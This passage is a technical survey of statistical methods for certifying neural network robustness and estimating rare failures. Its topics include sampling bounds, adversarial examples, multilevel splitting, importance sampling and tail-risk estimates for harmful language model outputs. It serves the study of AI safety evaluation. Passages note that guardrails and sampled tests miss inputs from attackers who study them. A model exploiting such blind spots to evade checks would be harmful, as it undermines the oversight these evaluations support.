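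Researchers later tried to prove that adversarial examples are unavoidable more generally. Shafahi and colleagues proved that even a perfect classifier has them in high dimensions, provided that each class is spread thinly enough over the space of images. Pal and colleagues replied in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (2023) that a robust classifier can exist only if at least one class is packed into a very small volume. The question is then whether classes of real photographs are spread out or concentrated in this way.

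Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, estimated the volumes of image classes in three datasets. The classes were tightly packed, and more so at higher resolution. For such data, Shafahi's lower bound on the probability of an adversarial example falls below zero, so it is uninformative. The estimates are rough because most of the images used were altered copies of a few hundred or a few thousand originals per class.

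Attacks nevertheless needed smaller changes as resolution increased. The researchers trained 192 networks on the same pictures at widths from 64 to 400 pixels and measured the mean squared change per value that was enough to fool a network on 90% of the images. For the most robust network at each size, this fell by a factor of about 6 to over 20 between the smallest and the largest images, depending on the dataset. The total length of the change grew by a factor of 1.3 to 2.7, because the largest images have 39 times as many values. Sensor noise should be compared with the change per value, and by that measure high-resolution images are easier to attack. The study does not establish whether the cause is the geometry of the data or the design of the networks.

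### Matching the measure to the threat

For sensor noise, violation probability is the right measure, provided that the assumed distribution resembles the real noise and the user accounts for how often the system runs. In the flat-boundary example, a camera that takes 30 pictures a second, with fresh noise in each, would lead to about three errors an hour.

Zhao makes the best recent case for probabilistic robustness. He links it to safety and reliability, and links worst-case robustness to security. Engineers state reliability requirements as failure rates, for example per hour or per demand, and accept a risk below some limit. They can use a violation probability to calculate that risk, but not a failed worst-case proof. *Science of Safe AI*, a 2025 workshop report, adds that designing for exaggerated worst cases can make a system so cautious that it becomes less safe.

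Fog is a harder case than independent noise because it changes many pixels in a coordinated way, so far more of the change may point towards a boundary. Ford and colleagues found that training on Gaussian noise and training on adversarial examples both made classifiers worse in fog and at altered contrast. On the most severe contrast change, the adversarially trained network was 55% accurate, compared with 85% for an ordinary one. File compression also mattered. One network classified 57% of very noisy images correctly, but only 10% once they had been saved as JPEG files. We therefore can't infer much about performance in bad weather from a violation probability for Gaussian noise or a proof for a small perturbation ball. Yet of the 15 studies in Zhao's overview of evaluation methods, 12 use noise limited by a standard distance, and only two use changes such as rotation.

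Wear raises a different problem, because the distribution of errors shifts as a sensor ages. In *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) object that users rarely know the noise distribution. They propose reporting the lowest probability of a correct decision across a set of distributions. If the set contains a single distribution, this is ordinary probabilistic robustness. If it contains every distribution on the perturbation ball, including those that always produce the same perturbation, this equals worst-case robustness. The two notions are thus extreme cases of the same measure, and the choice of set expresses what one believes about the sensor or the attacker. Their program searches mixtures of Gaussians for a bad distribution and may miss the worst one, so its result can be too optimistic.

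Only worst-case robustness protects against an attacker who knows the network. Ford and colleagues point out that errors under random noise already show that a network is insecure. But a network that almost never makes such errors can also be insecure, as the flat boundary shows.

If an attacker with limited means can only add random noise and try again, the violation probability bounds their chance of success. At 0.00003 per attempt, 1,000 attempts have a 3% chance of at least one success, and about 22,000 have an even chance. Limiting the number of attempts therefore protects against such attackers, at least until someone finds a failure that others can reuse.

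The defence weakens if attackers can learn from the system's answers. If the system returns scores that are linear in the input, an attacker can query the original image once, then query it again with each of the 3,072 values changed in turn. These 3,073 queries reveal the exact direction to the boundary, and a push of length 1 in that direction is enough. A partly correct guess also helps, because the necessary length is 1/c, where c is the cosine of the angle between the guess and the right direction. A guess with c = 0.2 needs a push of length 5, while a typical random direction needs about 55.

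Mu and Lim (2025) object to the probabilistic measure itself in *Get Global Guarantees*. They argue that the tolerance ε needs its own justification, and that a finite sample cannot verify whether the violation probability is below ε. But the radius in a worst-case claim needs justification too. They are right that a finite sample cannot establish the bound with certainty, but it can support the bound with a stated confidence.

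*PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) provides the strongest recent evidence for aiming at worst-case robustness. It compared 229 networks and found that training on adversarial examples usually improves both worst-case and probabilistic robustness, while training methods aimed at random noise improve worst-case robustness less. However, the noise-based methods keep accuracy on unaltered images higher, which matters for a system that nobody is likely to attack.

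## Guarantees from samples, with a stated confidence

A verifier has to analyse the network's weights to prove a bound on a violation probability, and it rarely succeeds for images with thousands of values. Sampling only requires running the network. The tester draws inputs from the stated distribution D, counts the violations and reports with confidence 1 − δ that the violation probability is at most ε.

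### The zero-failure rule

Suppose a tester draws n inputs independently from D and none of them violates the specification. If the true violation probability p were above ε, each input would pass with probability below 1 − ε, and all n would pass with probability below (1 − ε)ⁿ. The tester therefore picks n so that (1 − ε)ⁿ ≤ δ, which means

n ≥ ln(1/δ) / (−ln(1 − ε)).

For ε = δ = 0.001 this gives 6.9078/0.0010005 ≈ 6,904.3, so the tester needs 6,905 clean samples. The size of the network and the number of input values don't appear in the formula.

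A high confidence is cheap and a small tolerance is expensive. Lowering δ from one in a thousand to one in a billion only triples the number of samples. Lowering ε to one in a billion, with δ still at 0.001, raises it to about 6.9 billion. At three milliseconds per input, that test would take 240 days. (Rare-event methods can reach small probabilities with far fewer runs.)

The rule can also reject good networks. A network with p = 0.0001, a tenth of the permitted value, completes 6,905 samples without a failure only about half the time. A failed test is therefore weak evidence that a network misses the requirement.

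The stated confidence limits how often a bad network passes, but it doesn't limit the share of certificates that are false. For example, a laboratory that tests only bad networks will issue few certificates, but all of them will be false.

### When some samples fail

With k failures among n samples, the simplest upper limit comes from Hoeffding's inequality. With confidence 1 − δ,

p ≤ k/n + √(ln(1/δ) / (2n)).

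The margin is the same whether failures are common or rare, which makes it wasteful for rare ones. The Clopper–Pearson limit uses the exact binomial distribution instead. It is the value of p at which k or fewer failures would have probability exactly δ:

Σᵢ₌₀ᵏ C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = δ.

With k = 0 this is the zero-failure rule again. For 10,000 samples and δ = 0.001, the two upper limits are as follows.

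| Failures | Hoeffding | Clopper–Pearson |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.86% | 0.07% |
| 10 | 1.96% | 0.24% |
| 100 | 2.86% | 1.35% |
| 1,000 | 11.9% | 11.0% |

Certifying ε = 0.001 with the same δ takes 6,905 samples if none fails, about 9,230 if one fails and about 24,100 if ten fail. The tester has to choose one of these plans in advance. A tester who starts with 6,905 samples, sees one failure and continues to 9,230 gives a bad network two chances to pass, which raises the chance of certifying a network with p = ε from 0.1% to about 0.17%.

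### Stopping early without cheating

A test can adapt to its earlier results if it accounts for the extra chances of error. *Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks* (Baluta, Chua and colleagues, 2020) presents PROVERO, a program that does this. The user sets a threshold θ, a margin η and a failure chance δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, PROVERO returns "yes" if p ≤ θ and "no" if p > θ + η. Between these values it may return either answer, so in general a "yes" supports only the claim that p ≤ θ + η.

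PROVERO first tests whether p is close to zero or above θ, and then whether p is below θ + η or close to one. These tests need few samples because the alternatives are far apart. If neither gives an answer, the program halves the distance between the alternatives and tries again. If no earlier test gives an answer, it finally tests whether p is at most θ or above θ + η, which takes many more samples. It divides δ equally among all the tests it might run, so the total chance of a wrong answer stays below δ. With θ = 0.1, η = 0.001, δ = 0.01 and a true p of 0.3, it needs 4,246 samples, compared with 55 million for the fixed-size estimate that Baluta and colleagues use as a baseline.

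The PROVERO experiments covered 33 networks that read handwritten digits and five large photograph classifiers with 15 to 50 million hidden units. The input distribution D was uniform on a perturbation ball around each image. Fewer than 5% of the digit cases and 2% of the photograph cases ended without an answer. ERAN, a worst-case verifier, timed out on all five large networks. Worst-case verification is a much harder problem, however, because it must rule out even the rare failures that a "yes" from PROVERO allows and that an attacker could find.

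PROVERO's largest reported saving was on the digit networks, with θ = 0.0001, η = 0.001 and δ = 0.01. It used 80,424 samples on average, 687 times fewer than the baseline. But the baseline is a poor one, because a single binomial test with about 10,550 samples, which returns "yes" if at most four fail, meets both of PROVERO's guarantees at these settings. The median run used 83,121 samples, the total for all the tests in the sequence, so the easy questions usually did not decide the result. The adaptive method is useful when p may be far from the threshold, as in the example with p = 0.3.

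### Output sets and how far to enlarge them

A controller's specification is often a set in which its output must lie. The SAVER toolbox (Sivaramakrishnan, Pilipovsky and colleagues, 2024) measures each sampled output's signed distance from the set, which is negative inside and positive outside. If too many outputs fall outside, SAVER computes how far the set's boundary would have to move.

The toolbox has two rules for choosing the number of samples. One uses the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, which bounds the error of the whole distribution curve of distances at once. Keeping that error to at most 0.001 with 99.9% confidence requires ln(2/0.001)/(2 × 0.001²), or 3,800,452 samples. The other rule, from scenario optimisation, sets the boundary at the largest distance in the sample and requires 12,510 samples to cover 99.9% of outputs with the same confidence. But 6,905 samples would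 be enough, because there is only one quantity to choose and the argument behind the zero-failure rule applies directly.

In one example, a network steers a taxiing aircraft by estimating its position from noisy wing-camera images. The aircraft starts 5 metres off the centreline and should be within 1 metre of it after 100 metres, with probability at least 90%. Sivaramakrishnan and colleagues ran 381 simulations in two hours, and the controller failed the requirement. They then enlarged the limit to 1.9 metres using the distribution rule and to 2.25 metres using the scenario rule.

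These two figures have different guarantees. The 1.9-metre figure covers 90% of the simulated runs, but 381 runs determine the true percentage only to within 10 points, so the guarantee is for 80%. To guarantee 90% by this rule, the set would have to contain every simulated run.

*Data-Driven Certification of Neural Networks with Random Input Noise* (2020) had already shown how to certify safety from such sets. If a set contains the output with probability at least 1 − ε and every point in it is safe, the output is safe with at least that probability. *Probabilistic Robustness Certificates against Adversarial Attacks* applies sampling to training rather than to the inputs of a finished network. It treats training as a random process and uses scenario optimisation to certify how much tampering with the training data the process tolerates.

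### Sampling the points, checking each neighbourhood

The methods so far check individual outputs. A tester can also draw images from D and determine how far each one is from the nearest input on which the network's decision changes. *Probably Approximately Global Robustness Certification* (Blohm, Indri and colleagues, 2025) builds a guarantee for the whole input distribution this way.

For each image, the method records the distance to the nearest change of decision, measured by a local robustness checker, and the softmax score, a number between 0 and 1 that the network attaches to its chosen class. For any distance ρ and score κ, the counterexamples are the images with a score of at least κ whose decision changes within ρ. The sample should be an ε-net, which contains at least one point from every such region of counterexamples with probability ε or more. If it is, any region with no sample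 points has probability below ε.

The number of samples needed for an ε-net depends on the VC dimension of the family of regions, which is the size of the largest set of points that the regions can divide in every possible way. Here each region is a quadrant in a plane with two axes, distance and score, so the VC dimension is 2 for any network and any image size. With ε = 0.0001 and δ = 0.01, Blohm and colleagues need 989,534 images. For every score κ that at least 1% of images reach, the user can then read off a distance ρ such that the decision changes within ρ for fewer than 1% (0.0001/0.01) of the images scoring at least κ.

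For a single pair (ρ, κ) fixed in advance, the zero-failure rule would need only about 46,000 images. The other 940,000 are needed because the pair can be chosen after seeing the results. The zero-failure rule's sample size, like that of ε-nets, does not depend on the input dimension. High dimensions instead make the local checker's task harder.

The guarantee is therefore only as strong as that checker. With bound propagation, the measured distance is a proved lower limit. With a gradient-based attack, the guarantee covers only how often this attack would succeed within ρ, and a better attack might succeed more often. *Black-box Certification and Learning under Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) finds cases in which no checker limited to querying labels can certify robustness, even though about 1/ε² sampled points are enough to average over the distribution.

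Blohm and colleagues carried out 230 runs on 40 networks with up to 9.5 million parameters, and checked each guarantee against 10,000 test images. The test images were consistent with the guarantee in 211 runs and inconsistent with it in 19. That is more inconsistent runs than δ = 0.01 would suggest, although the check itself has sampling error. The researchers trace many of the 19 to particular splits of the data. They also only imitated independent draws, by adding Gaussian noise to validation images, and a million noisy copies of a much smaller set provide little information about new images.

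### Sampling inside a proof

Bound propagation encloses each unstable ReLU between straight lines, and how closely they fit depends on the limits l and u on the ReLU's input. Looseness accumulates from layer to layer. In *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification*, Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli (2025) replace the proved limits with the smallest and largest values found at random points in the perturbation ball. Their method, PT-LiRPA, then propagates bounds as usual. The lines fit more closely, but the sampled range is almost always narrower than the true one, so the bounds may not hold for some inputs in the ball.

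The weaker of the paper's two guarantees relies on a 1942 result by the statistician Samuel Wilks and covers only a chosen fraction of the ball. It sets the number of samples with the zero-failure rule, which is correct for one end of a range. For both ends together, 6,905 samples leave a 0.8% chance that the guarantee fails instead of 0.1%, and reaching 0.1% takes about 9,230 samples. Bound propagation also adds little to this guarantee, because running the whole network on 6,905 random points and seeing no failure supports the same kind of claim.

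The stronger guarantee is meant to hold for every input in the ball. To obtain it, the method extends each sampled range by an amount estimated from the gaps between the most extreme values, and divides the allowed probability of failure among the neurons. The guarantee assumes that the extremes follow a particular limiting distribution and that the sample is large enough for that distribution to apply.

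The estimated range can miss true values even after the correction. Marzari and colleagues illustrate the method on a network with two inputs, in which one hidden neuron's pre-activation value ranges over [−5, 7]. After 10,000 samples and the correction, the estimated range is [−5.02, 6.99], which leaves out the true maximum. The final output bounds still hold because the straight lines used to bound the activation function have slack.

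The gap can be far wider with more inputs. A hypothetical neuron that averages the changes to 784 pixels, each between −r and r, has a true range of [−r, r]. But 350,000 random points would typically reach only about ±0.1r, because independent changes mostly cancel. In the paper's tests with that many samples, the corrections averaged about 8% of the most extreme value, which would still leave the estimated range here far short of [−r, r].

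On a five-layer classifier of small colour photographs, PT-LiRPA certified an average radius of 0.00874, which is 3.31 times PROVEN's and 3.62 times that of CROWN, a worst-case method from 2018. Each average covers ten images. On other networks the gain over PROVEN was as low as 0.4%. Because CROWN proves its radius for every input, part of the difference may come from PT-LiRPA's weaker guarantee rather than from better analysis.

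PT-LiRPA also declared safe eight contest problems that α,β-CROWN had left undecided within the time limit, two of 72 on one benchmark and six of 24 on another. Marzari and colleagues had no exact answers to compare these with. The method gives useful evidence in such cases, but an attacker looks for the extreme inputs that random samples miss.

### Conformal prediction: a guarantee on average

With conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed, a classifier returns a set of labels instead of one. The set contains the right label with a stated probability.

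In the usual version, the designer sets aside n labelled examples that played no part in training and scores how badly the network did on each, for instance as one minus the probability it gave to the correct label. With n = 999 and a target of 95%, the designer takes the 950th smallest score as a cut-off. For a new input, the classifier returns every label whose score is at or below the cut-off. If the new example comes from the same distribution, its correct label's score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking, so the returned set contains that label with probability 95%. This holds however bad the network is, but a worse network returns larger sets.

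The 95% is an average over inputs. Suppose 90% of pictures are taken by day and 10% at night. If a classifier's sets contain the right label for 99% of the day pictures and 59% of the night pictures, it meets the target exactly. Designers can calibrate on day and night pictures separately if they have enough examples of each. But without assumptions about the distribution, no method can guarantee 95% for every individual input and still return sets small enough to be useful.

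This coverage is also an average over possible sets of 999 calibration examples. With an unlucky set, the true coverage might be 93.5%. To have 99.9% confidence that the coverage is at least 95%, the designer has to move the cut-off to about the 970th score. Likewise, in SAVER's problem, after 999 samples the next output lies within the largest distance seen so far with probability 99.9% on average. To have 99.9% confidence that this probability is at least 99.9%, the designer needs the 6,905 samples given by the zero-failure rule.

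The guarantee for conformal sets concerns the correct label for inputs drawn from D and doesn't extend to a perturbation ball. The zero-failure rule can apply to a single image if D is the distribution of noise around it, but it then limits only how often the noise causes an error. Of these guarantees, only a worst-case proof covers every input in the ball.

### Where the assumptions fail

Samples can easily fail to be independent. At 30 frames a second, 6,905 video frames cover less than four minutes of driving, and neighbouring frames are nearly the same. If the frames come from 100 separate scenes and the network does equally well throughout each scene, the tester effectively has 100 samples. A clean result then supports ε = 6.7% instead of 0.1%.

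The samples must also come from the distribution named in the certificate. Blohm and colleagues prove how their guarantee weakens when they don't. If the two distributions differ by at most Λ in the probability of any event, the bound of 1% becomes (0.0001 + Λ)/(0.01 − Λ). With Λ = 0.001 it is already 12%, and with Λ = 0.005 it exceeds 100%. (Changes in the inputs after deployment cause the same problem.)

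Reusing the test set can destroy the guarantee. If developers see the failing inputs and correct the network on them, it will pass the same test however often it fails on other inputs. They need a fresh sample after each such change. Testers can reuse a sample if they keep it secret and announce only "pass" or "fail". Until the first pass, the developers have heard only "fail", so they can't fit the next version to particular test inputs. Dividing δ by the planned number of attempts is then enough to keep the guarantee. For 1,000 attempts at ε = 0.001 and an overall δ of 0.001, the sample has to grow from 6,905 to 13,809 inputs.

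The same division covers many certificates at once, even if their errors are related. Baluta and colleagues ran PROVERO on 36,971 cases with δ = 0.01 for each, which allows for about 370 wrong answers. For 99.9% confidence that 10,000 certificates with ε = 0.001 are all correct, δ must be one in ten million for each. That takes 16,111 clean samples per certificate, a little more than twice the number needed for a single certificate at the same confidence.

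## Estimating rare failures and certifying language models

If a network fails once in 100 million inputs, a tester who runs a million random inputs will almost certainly see no failure. The zero-failure rule still gives an upper limit on the failure rate of about 7 in a million at 99.9% confidence, nearly 700 times the true value. Methods for rare events push the samples towards failures and correct for this afterwards. They can estimate much smaller probabilities, though usually without a guaranteed limit on the error.

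### Multilevel splitting

Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, adapted a method that dates from 1951, when physicists used it to calculate how particles pass through matter. Let g again be a score that is negative when an input violates the specification. For levels L₁ > L₂ > … > L₇ > 0, the violation probability is a product of eight factors:

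P[g < 0] = P[g < L₁] × P[g < L₂ | g < L₁] × … × P[g < 0 | g < L₇].

If every factor is 0.1, the product is 0.1⁸ = 10⁻⁸, yet each factor is large enough to estimate from a modest sample. The adaptive version chooses the levels as it goes:

1. Draw 10,000 inputs from D and compute their scores.
2. Set the level so that a tenth of the scores lie below it.
3. Discard the other inputs and copy the survivors until there are 10,000 again.
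4. Move each copy by a series of small random steps that respect D, and reject any step that takes the score above the level. The copies then spread out over the remaining region.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the level would reach zero. Multiply the fractions.

If 23% of the inputs violate the specification after seven rounds, the estimate is 0.1⁷ × 0.23 = 2.3 × 10⁻⁸.

With eight factors of 0.1, fixed levels and 10,000 independent inputs at each level, the relative standard error is about 8.5%. Plain sampling would need 14 billion inputs for the same precision. But each random step also requires running the network, so at 1,000 steps per copy, seven rounds take 70 million runs, about 200 times fewer than plain sampling.

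Webb and colleagues tested the method on a network with six inputs that predicts whether two cars will collide. Exact verifiers had already checked 500 properties of this network and found that 328 held and 172 had violations. Splitting found a violation of each of the 172, typically in about three seconds. Plain sampling took three minutes and 10 billion inputs per property, and missed the violations of eight properties. They also ran splitting on an image classifier with about two million parameters. An estimate took 5 to 15 minutes and agreed with plain sampling wherever failures were common enough to compare the two.

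Anyone can confirm a violation that the method finds by running the network on that input. An estimate of zero, however, does not prove that no violation exists. If none exists, the levels never reach zero, so the program stops once its running estimate falls below a cut-off. In one experiment the cut-off was e⁻²⁵⁰, or about 10⁻¹⁰⁹. Even a cut-off that low can miss an adversarial example, since the failures in the earlier flat-boundary example filled less than 10⁻¹⁹⁰ of the ball.

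### Why close agreement between runs is not a guarantee

The splitting estimate is unbiased if the scores have a continuous distribution and the method can draw perfect samples from each region, but small random steps only approximate such samples. Webb and colleagues found that keeping more than a tenth of the inputs at each level introduced some bias, and that problems with more input values needed more steps. The estimates varied so little over 30 runs that the error bars were barely visible.

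Low variation between runs can be misleading, though. Suppose violations occur in two separate regions. The first has probability 10⁻⁸, and the scores fall gradually towards it. The second has probability 10⁻⁶, but the scores around it stay high until very close to it, so small steps cannot reach it. About 99 runs in 100 start with no input in the second region and return roughly 10⁻⁸, a hundredth of the true value. The probability that all 30 of a set of 30 runs do this is 74%.

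Later work obtained a confidence interval by replacing only the worst of N inputs at each step. Guyader and colleagues showed in 2011 that, under ideal conditions, the number of steps needed to reach a violation probability p has a Poisson distribution with mean N ln(1/p). With N = 1,000 and p = 10⁻⁸, the mean is 18,421 and the standard deviation is 136, so p can be estimated to within a factor of about 1.3 at 95% confidence. Tit, Furon and Rousset applied this method to neural networks in 2021. The interval holds for a finite number of inputs, but only if each replacement is drawn independently from the current region, and generating replacements by small random steps does not ensure this.

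### Importance sampling

The other standard method draws inputs from a second distribution q, under which failures are common. It weights each failure x by D(x)/q(x), the ratio of its probabilities under the two distributions, and gives every other input zero weight. The average weight is an unbiased estimate of the violation probability, as long as q can produce every failure that D can.

In the flat-boundary example, Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.25 crosses a boundary at distance 1 with probability 0.00003. If the tester shifts the centre of the noise onto the boundary, half the samples cross it. It then takes about 450 samples to reach a relative standard error of 10%, compared with 3.2 million for plain sampling.

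Choosing q requires knowing where the failures are. Suppose a second boundary lies at the same distance on the opposite side, which doubles the true probability. A sample from the shifted noise would have to land eight standard deviations from its mean to cross that boundary, which practically never happens. The estimate therefore stays at half the true value, and the error can't be detected from the samples.

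### Certificates over a distribution of prompts

Layer-by-layer proofs do not scale to current language models, which commonly have billions of parameters. Even small vision transformers were hard for the leading tool in the 2026 contest. Researchers therefore certify language models by sampling.

A language model writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and a program draws one. A setting called the temperature controls how often the program picks unlikely tokens. At temperature zero it always picks the most probable one. Chance can enter through the prompt as well as the answer. The specification usually also depends on a judge, which is a program or person that labels answers as acceptable or not.

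Suppose a tester draws prompts independently from a stated distribution, samples one answer to each, and counts the answers that the judge rejects. The Clopper–Pearson limit then bounds the probability, averaged over prompts and answers, that this judge rejects an answer from this model at this temperature, and it applies to models of any size. For example, if the judge rejects none of 50 answers, the upper limit at 95% confidence is 5.8%.

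Chaudhary, Singh and colleagues have built such certificates for bias and for knowledge. For bias, they put random text in front of questions that differ only in the group of people they mention. For knowledge, they generate multi-step questions at random from a database of facts. Each certificate gives an interval for the probability of an unbiased or correct response, and it applies only to the distribution from which the prompts were drawn.

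*Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) applies the same limit to a guardrail, a language model that decides which inputs to let through. The designer has N candidate instructions for the guardrail and a fresh sample of malicious inputs. For each candidate, the method computes an upper limit on the share of malicious inputs that the guardrail misses, with δ divided equally among the N candidates. It keeps the candidates whose limit is low enough, and the designer can choose freely among them. With a permitted miss rate of 1% and δ = 0.001, a candidate that misses nothing needs a sample of 688 malicious inputs to qualify if it is the only candidate, and 1,077 if there are 50. The guarantee covers malicious inputs like those in the sample, but not new ones written by an attacker who has studied the guardrail.

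### A certain lower bound for a single prompt

Many applications need a bound for a single prompt, where only the answer is random. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) computes a lower bound on the probability of a harmful answer. This bound holds with no failure chance δ.

The possible answers form a tree in which each branch adds a token. The probability of a partial answer is the product of its token probabilities, which the model supplies exactly. By definition, a partial answer that the judge flags stays harmful however it continues. The program explores part of the tree and adds up the probabilities of the separate branches that the judge flags. This sum is a lower bound on the true probability of a harmful answer. To decide which branches to explore first, the program looks for internal activations that resemble those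 of harmful answers. If this guidance is poor, the bound is low but still valid.

The lower bounds are very small in practice. With a budget of 1,000 tokens, the best lower bound for one prompt and Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model, was 6 × 10⁻⁷. Plain sampling with the same budget found no harmful answer and gave an upper limit of 4.9% at 95% confidence. The true probability could lie anywhere between the two. For Phi-4, another open model, the upper limit on a different prompt was 26%, because 1,000 tokens were enough for only about 12 answers. Subtracting the probabilities of completed harmless answers from 1 would also give a guaranteed upper bound, as in branch and bound, but Nazeri and colleagues do not compute one.

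In most of these experiments, the judge flagged any answer that contained one of three terms. One flagged answer warned that the act in question was illegal before naming a common networking tool. The bound is therefore proven only for the appearance of those terms, which is a rough proxy for harm.

### Estimating how often a model answers harmfully

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, first measured how much harmful behavior a test can miss if it checks only one answer per request. They gave 313 harmful requests to five safety-trained models and counted the requests for which a language model acting as judge rated at least one answer harmful.

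| Model | Most probable answer only | 10,000 sampled answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The right-hand column is very sensitive to the judge's errors. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 50,000, and each request gets 10,000 harmless answers, the judge will flag at least one answer for about 18% of requests. That error rate alone could produce the result for Olmo. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that such judges make mistakes, but ordinary tests of a judge are far too small to measure an error rate this low.

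Sampling 10,000 answers to every request takes a lot of compute, so they used importance sampling. They compared a model's average internal activations on harmful and harmless examples, then added a multiple of the difference to its activations during generation. The altered model produces harmful answers more often and serves as q, the distribution they sample from. Each harmful answer is weighted by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered model.

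These weights can vary enormously because each is the product of the ratios for individual tokens. A ratio of 0.9 for each of 100 tokens gives a weight of 0.00003. To limit the variation, the method mixes the two models' token probabilities and can return to the original model after the first few tokens. It chooses the settings using a tenth of the requests. With 1,000 answers per request, most estimates agreed with those from 10,000 plain samples. The overall saving was 10- to 20-fold.

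The comparison left out requests for which plain sampling found no harmful answer, so it gives little evidence about probabilities well below 1 in 10,000. One reported estimate is 5 × 10⁻¹², and a tester would need about 200 billion plain samples to expect a single failure at that rate. The true probability could be much higher if the original model can give harmful answers that the altered one rarely gives. Each estimate applies to a given model, request and judge, and has no guaranteed limit on its error.

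Rewording a request can change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. Another language model wrote 25 ordinary rewordings of each of 309 requests. For one request about spreading prejudice, Phi-4's estimated probability was about one in a million for the original and 19% for the worst rewording. A bound for a single prompt is therefore a poor guide to how the model answers the same request in other words.

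### Rare outputs that a search may never find

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) compared importance sampling with a method that does not require finding an input that causes a failure. The task was to estimate how often a language model, given random prompts, would output a particular rare token next. The model always chose its most probable next token, so all the randomness came from the prompts.

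They used transformers with one, two or four layers and eight prompt distributions, such as random English words or pieces of Python code. They drew each token in a prompt independently of the others. For each model and distribution, they selected 256 target tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, which they had measured by running 4.3 billion prompts. Each method could use only 65,536 runs of the model.

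One version of importance sampling sampled input tokens more often if they tended to raise the target token's score. Another changed a prompt one token at a time in a random walk towards higher scores. The alternative, activation extrapolation, records the model's internal activations just before the output and splits each into two uncorrelated parts. It then treats the parts as independent and combines every first part with every second part, so 65,536 samples yield 4.3 billion artificial ones. Some of these produce the target token even if no real prompt did.

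Of the two approaches, importance sampling gave more accurate estimates, and both were more accurate than plain sampling. Wu and Hilton still argue for methods that do not search for failures. Their example is a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a function whose outputs look random. Finding an input that produces a given output is infeasible, but the probability of that output is easy to estimate by treating the function as random.

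Wu and Hilton's ranking depends on a correction that a tester could not make in practice. Many estimates were exactly zero, and their accuracy measure could not be used with zeros, so they adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the known probabilities. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) repeated the comparison with a measure that works with zeros. Importance sampling did worse this time because it often found no suitable prompt for the rarest tokens.

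Parulekar and Liu also applied multilevel splitting to the activations. When over- and underestimates counted about equally, it was the most accurate method for the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with activation extrapolation for the two-layer model. When underestimates counted more heavily, activation extrapolation did better because it tends to overestimate. The reference values are uncertain because a token with probability 10⁻⁹ appears about four times in 4.3 billion prompts, which gives its measured frequency a standard error of 48%.

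Splitting on activations adds two sources of error. The method samples from a distribution fitted to the activations, and this distribution may have the wrong shape in the tails. The method can also reach activations that no text produces. Parulekar and Liu therefore describe their results as diagnostic evidence rather than certified bounds.

Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, pass a description of the input distribution through the network layer by layer instead of drawing samples. The description starts with means and covariances and adds higher-order terms, which measure how far the distribution is from a Gaussian. In one test, with about as much computation as 5,695 plain samples, the relative error stayed below 30% for probabilities as low as about 2 in a million.

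This method resembles bound propagation, but it produces an approximation without guaranteed bounds. The theory covers wide, randomly initialized networks with Gaussian inputs, and the error guarantee is an average over such networks. Training gives the weights a structure that the method does not account for, and extending it to trained networks remains an open problem.

### Forecasting from a small test to a large deployment

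Developers may test a model on thousands of queries and then deploy it to answer billions. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict failures at the larger scale. They define a query's elicitation probability as the chance that a randomly sampled answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. Even if no answer in the test shows that behaviour, some queries have higher elicitation probabilities than others.

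Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one query in n reaches. The forecast assumes that, for large n,

−log Q(n) = C · n^(−β),

where the test data determine the constants C and β. The assumption comes from extreme value theory, which describes the largest values in big samples. Suppose one query in 100 reaches an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁶ and one in 1,000 reaches 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If it shrinks by a third with every further factor of ten, it will be 2.67 for one query in 10,000 and 1.78 for one in 100,000. The worst of 100,000 queries should then have an elicitation probability of about 10⁻¹·⁷⁸, or 1.7%.

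Jones and colleagues fitted the formula to the ten highest values in each test. They generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances and evaluated two Claude models and their base versions. They used tests with 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value in 72% of cases, but the average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been very far off. About a third of the forecasts were too low, which is more dangerous than being too high.

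Most of these experiments measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, because the model can compute this in a single pass. Answers that gave the same information in other words did not count. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled at least 100 answers to each query and searched them for a keyword. The method correctly predicted in 75% of cases whether the worst query would elicit the keyword more than half the time.

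Small risks can also add up. If 100,000 queries each have a 1 in 100,000 probability of eliciting a harmful answer, the probability of at least one harmful answer is 63%. Forecasts of combined risk based on 1,000 test queries were off by a factor of 20 on average.

Angell and colleagues replaced the fixed sentence with their importance-sampling estimates, which count any answer that the judge labels harmful. They used 30% of the reworded requests to predict the highest risk among the other 70%, and the predictions were close. But if they split the rewordings at random, as their description suggests, nearly every request in the 70% was a rewording of one in the 30%. Predicting the risk of requests on new subjects may be harder.

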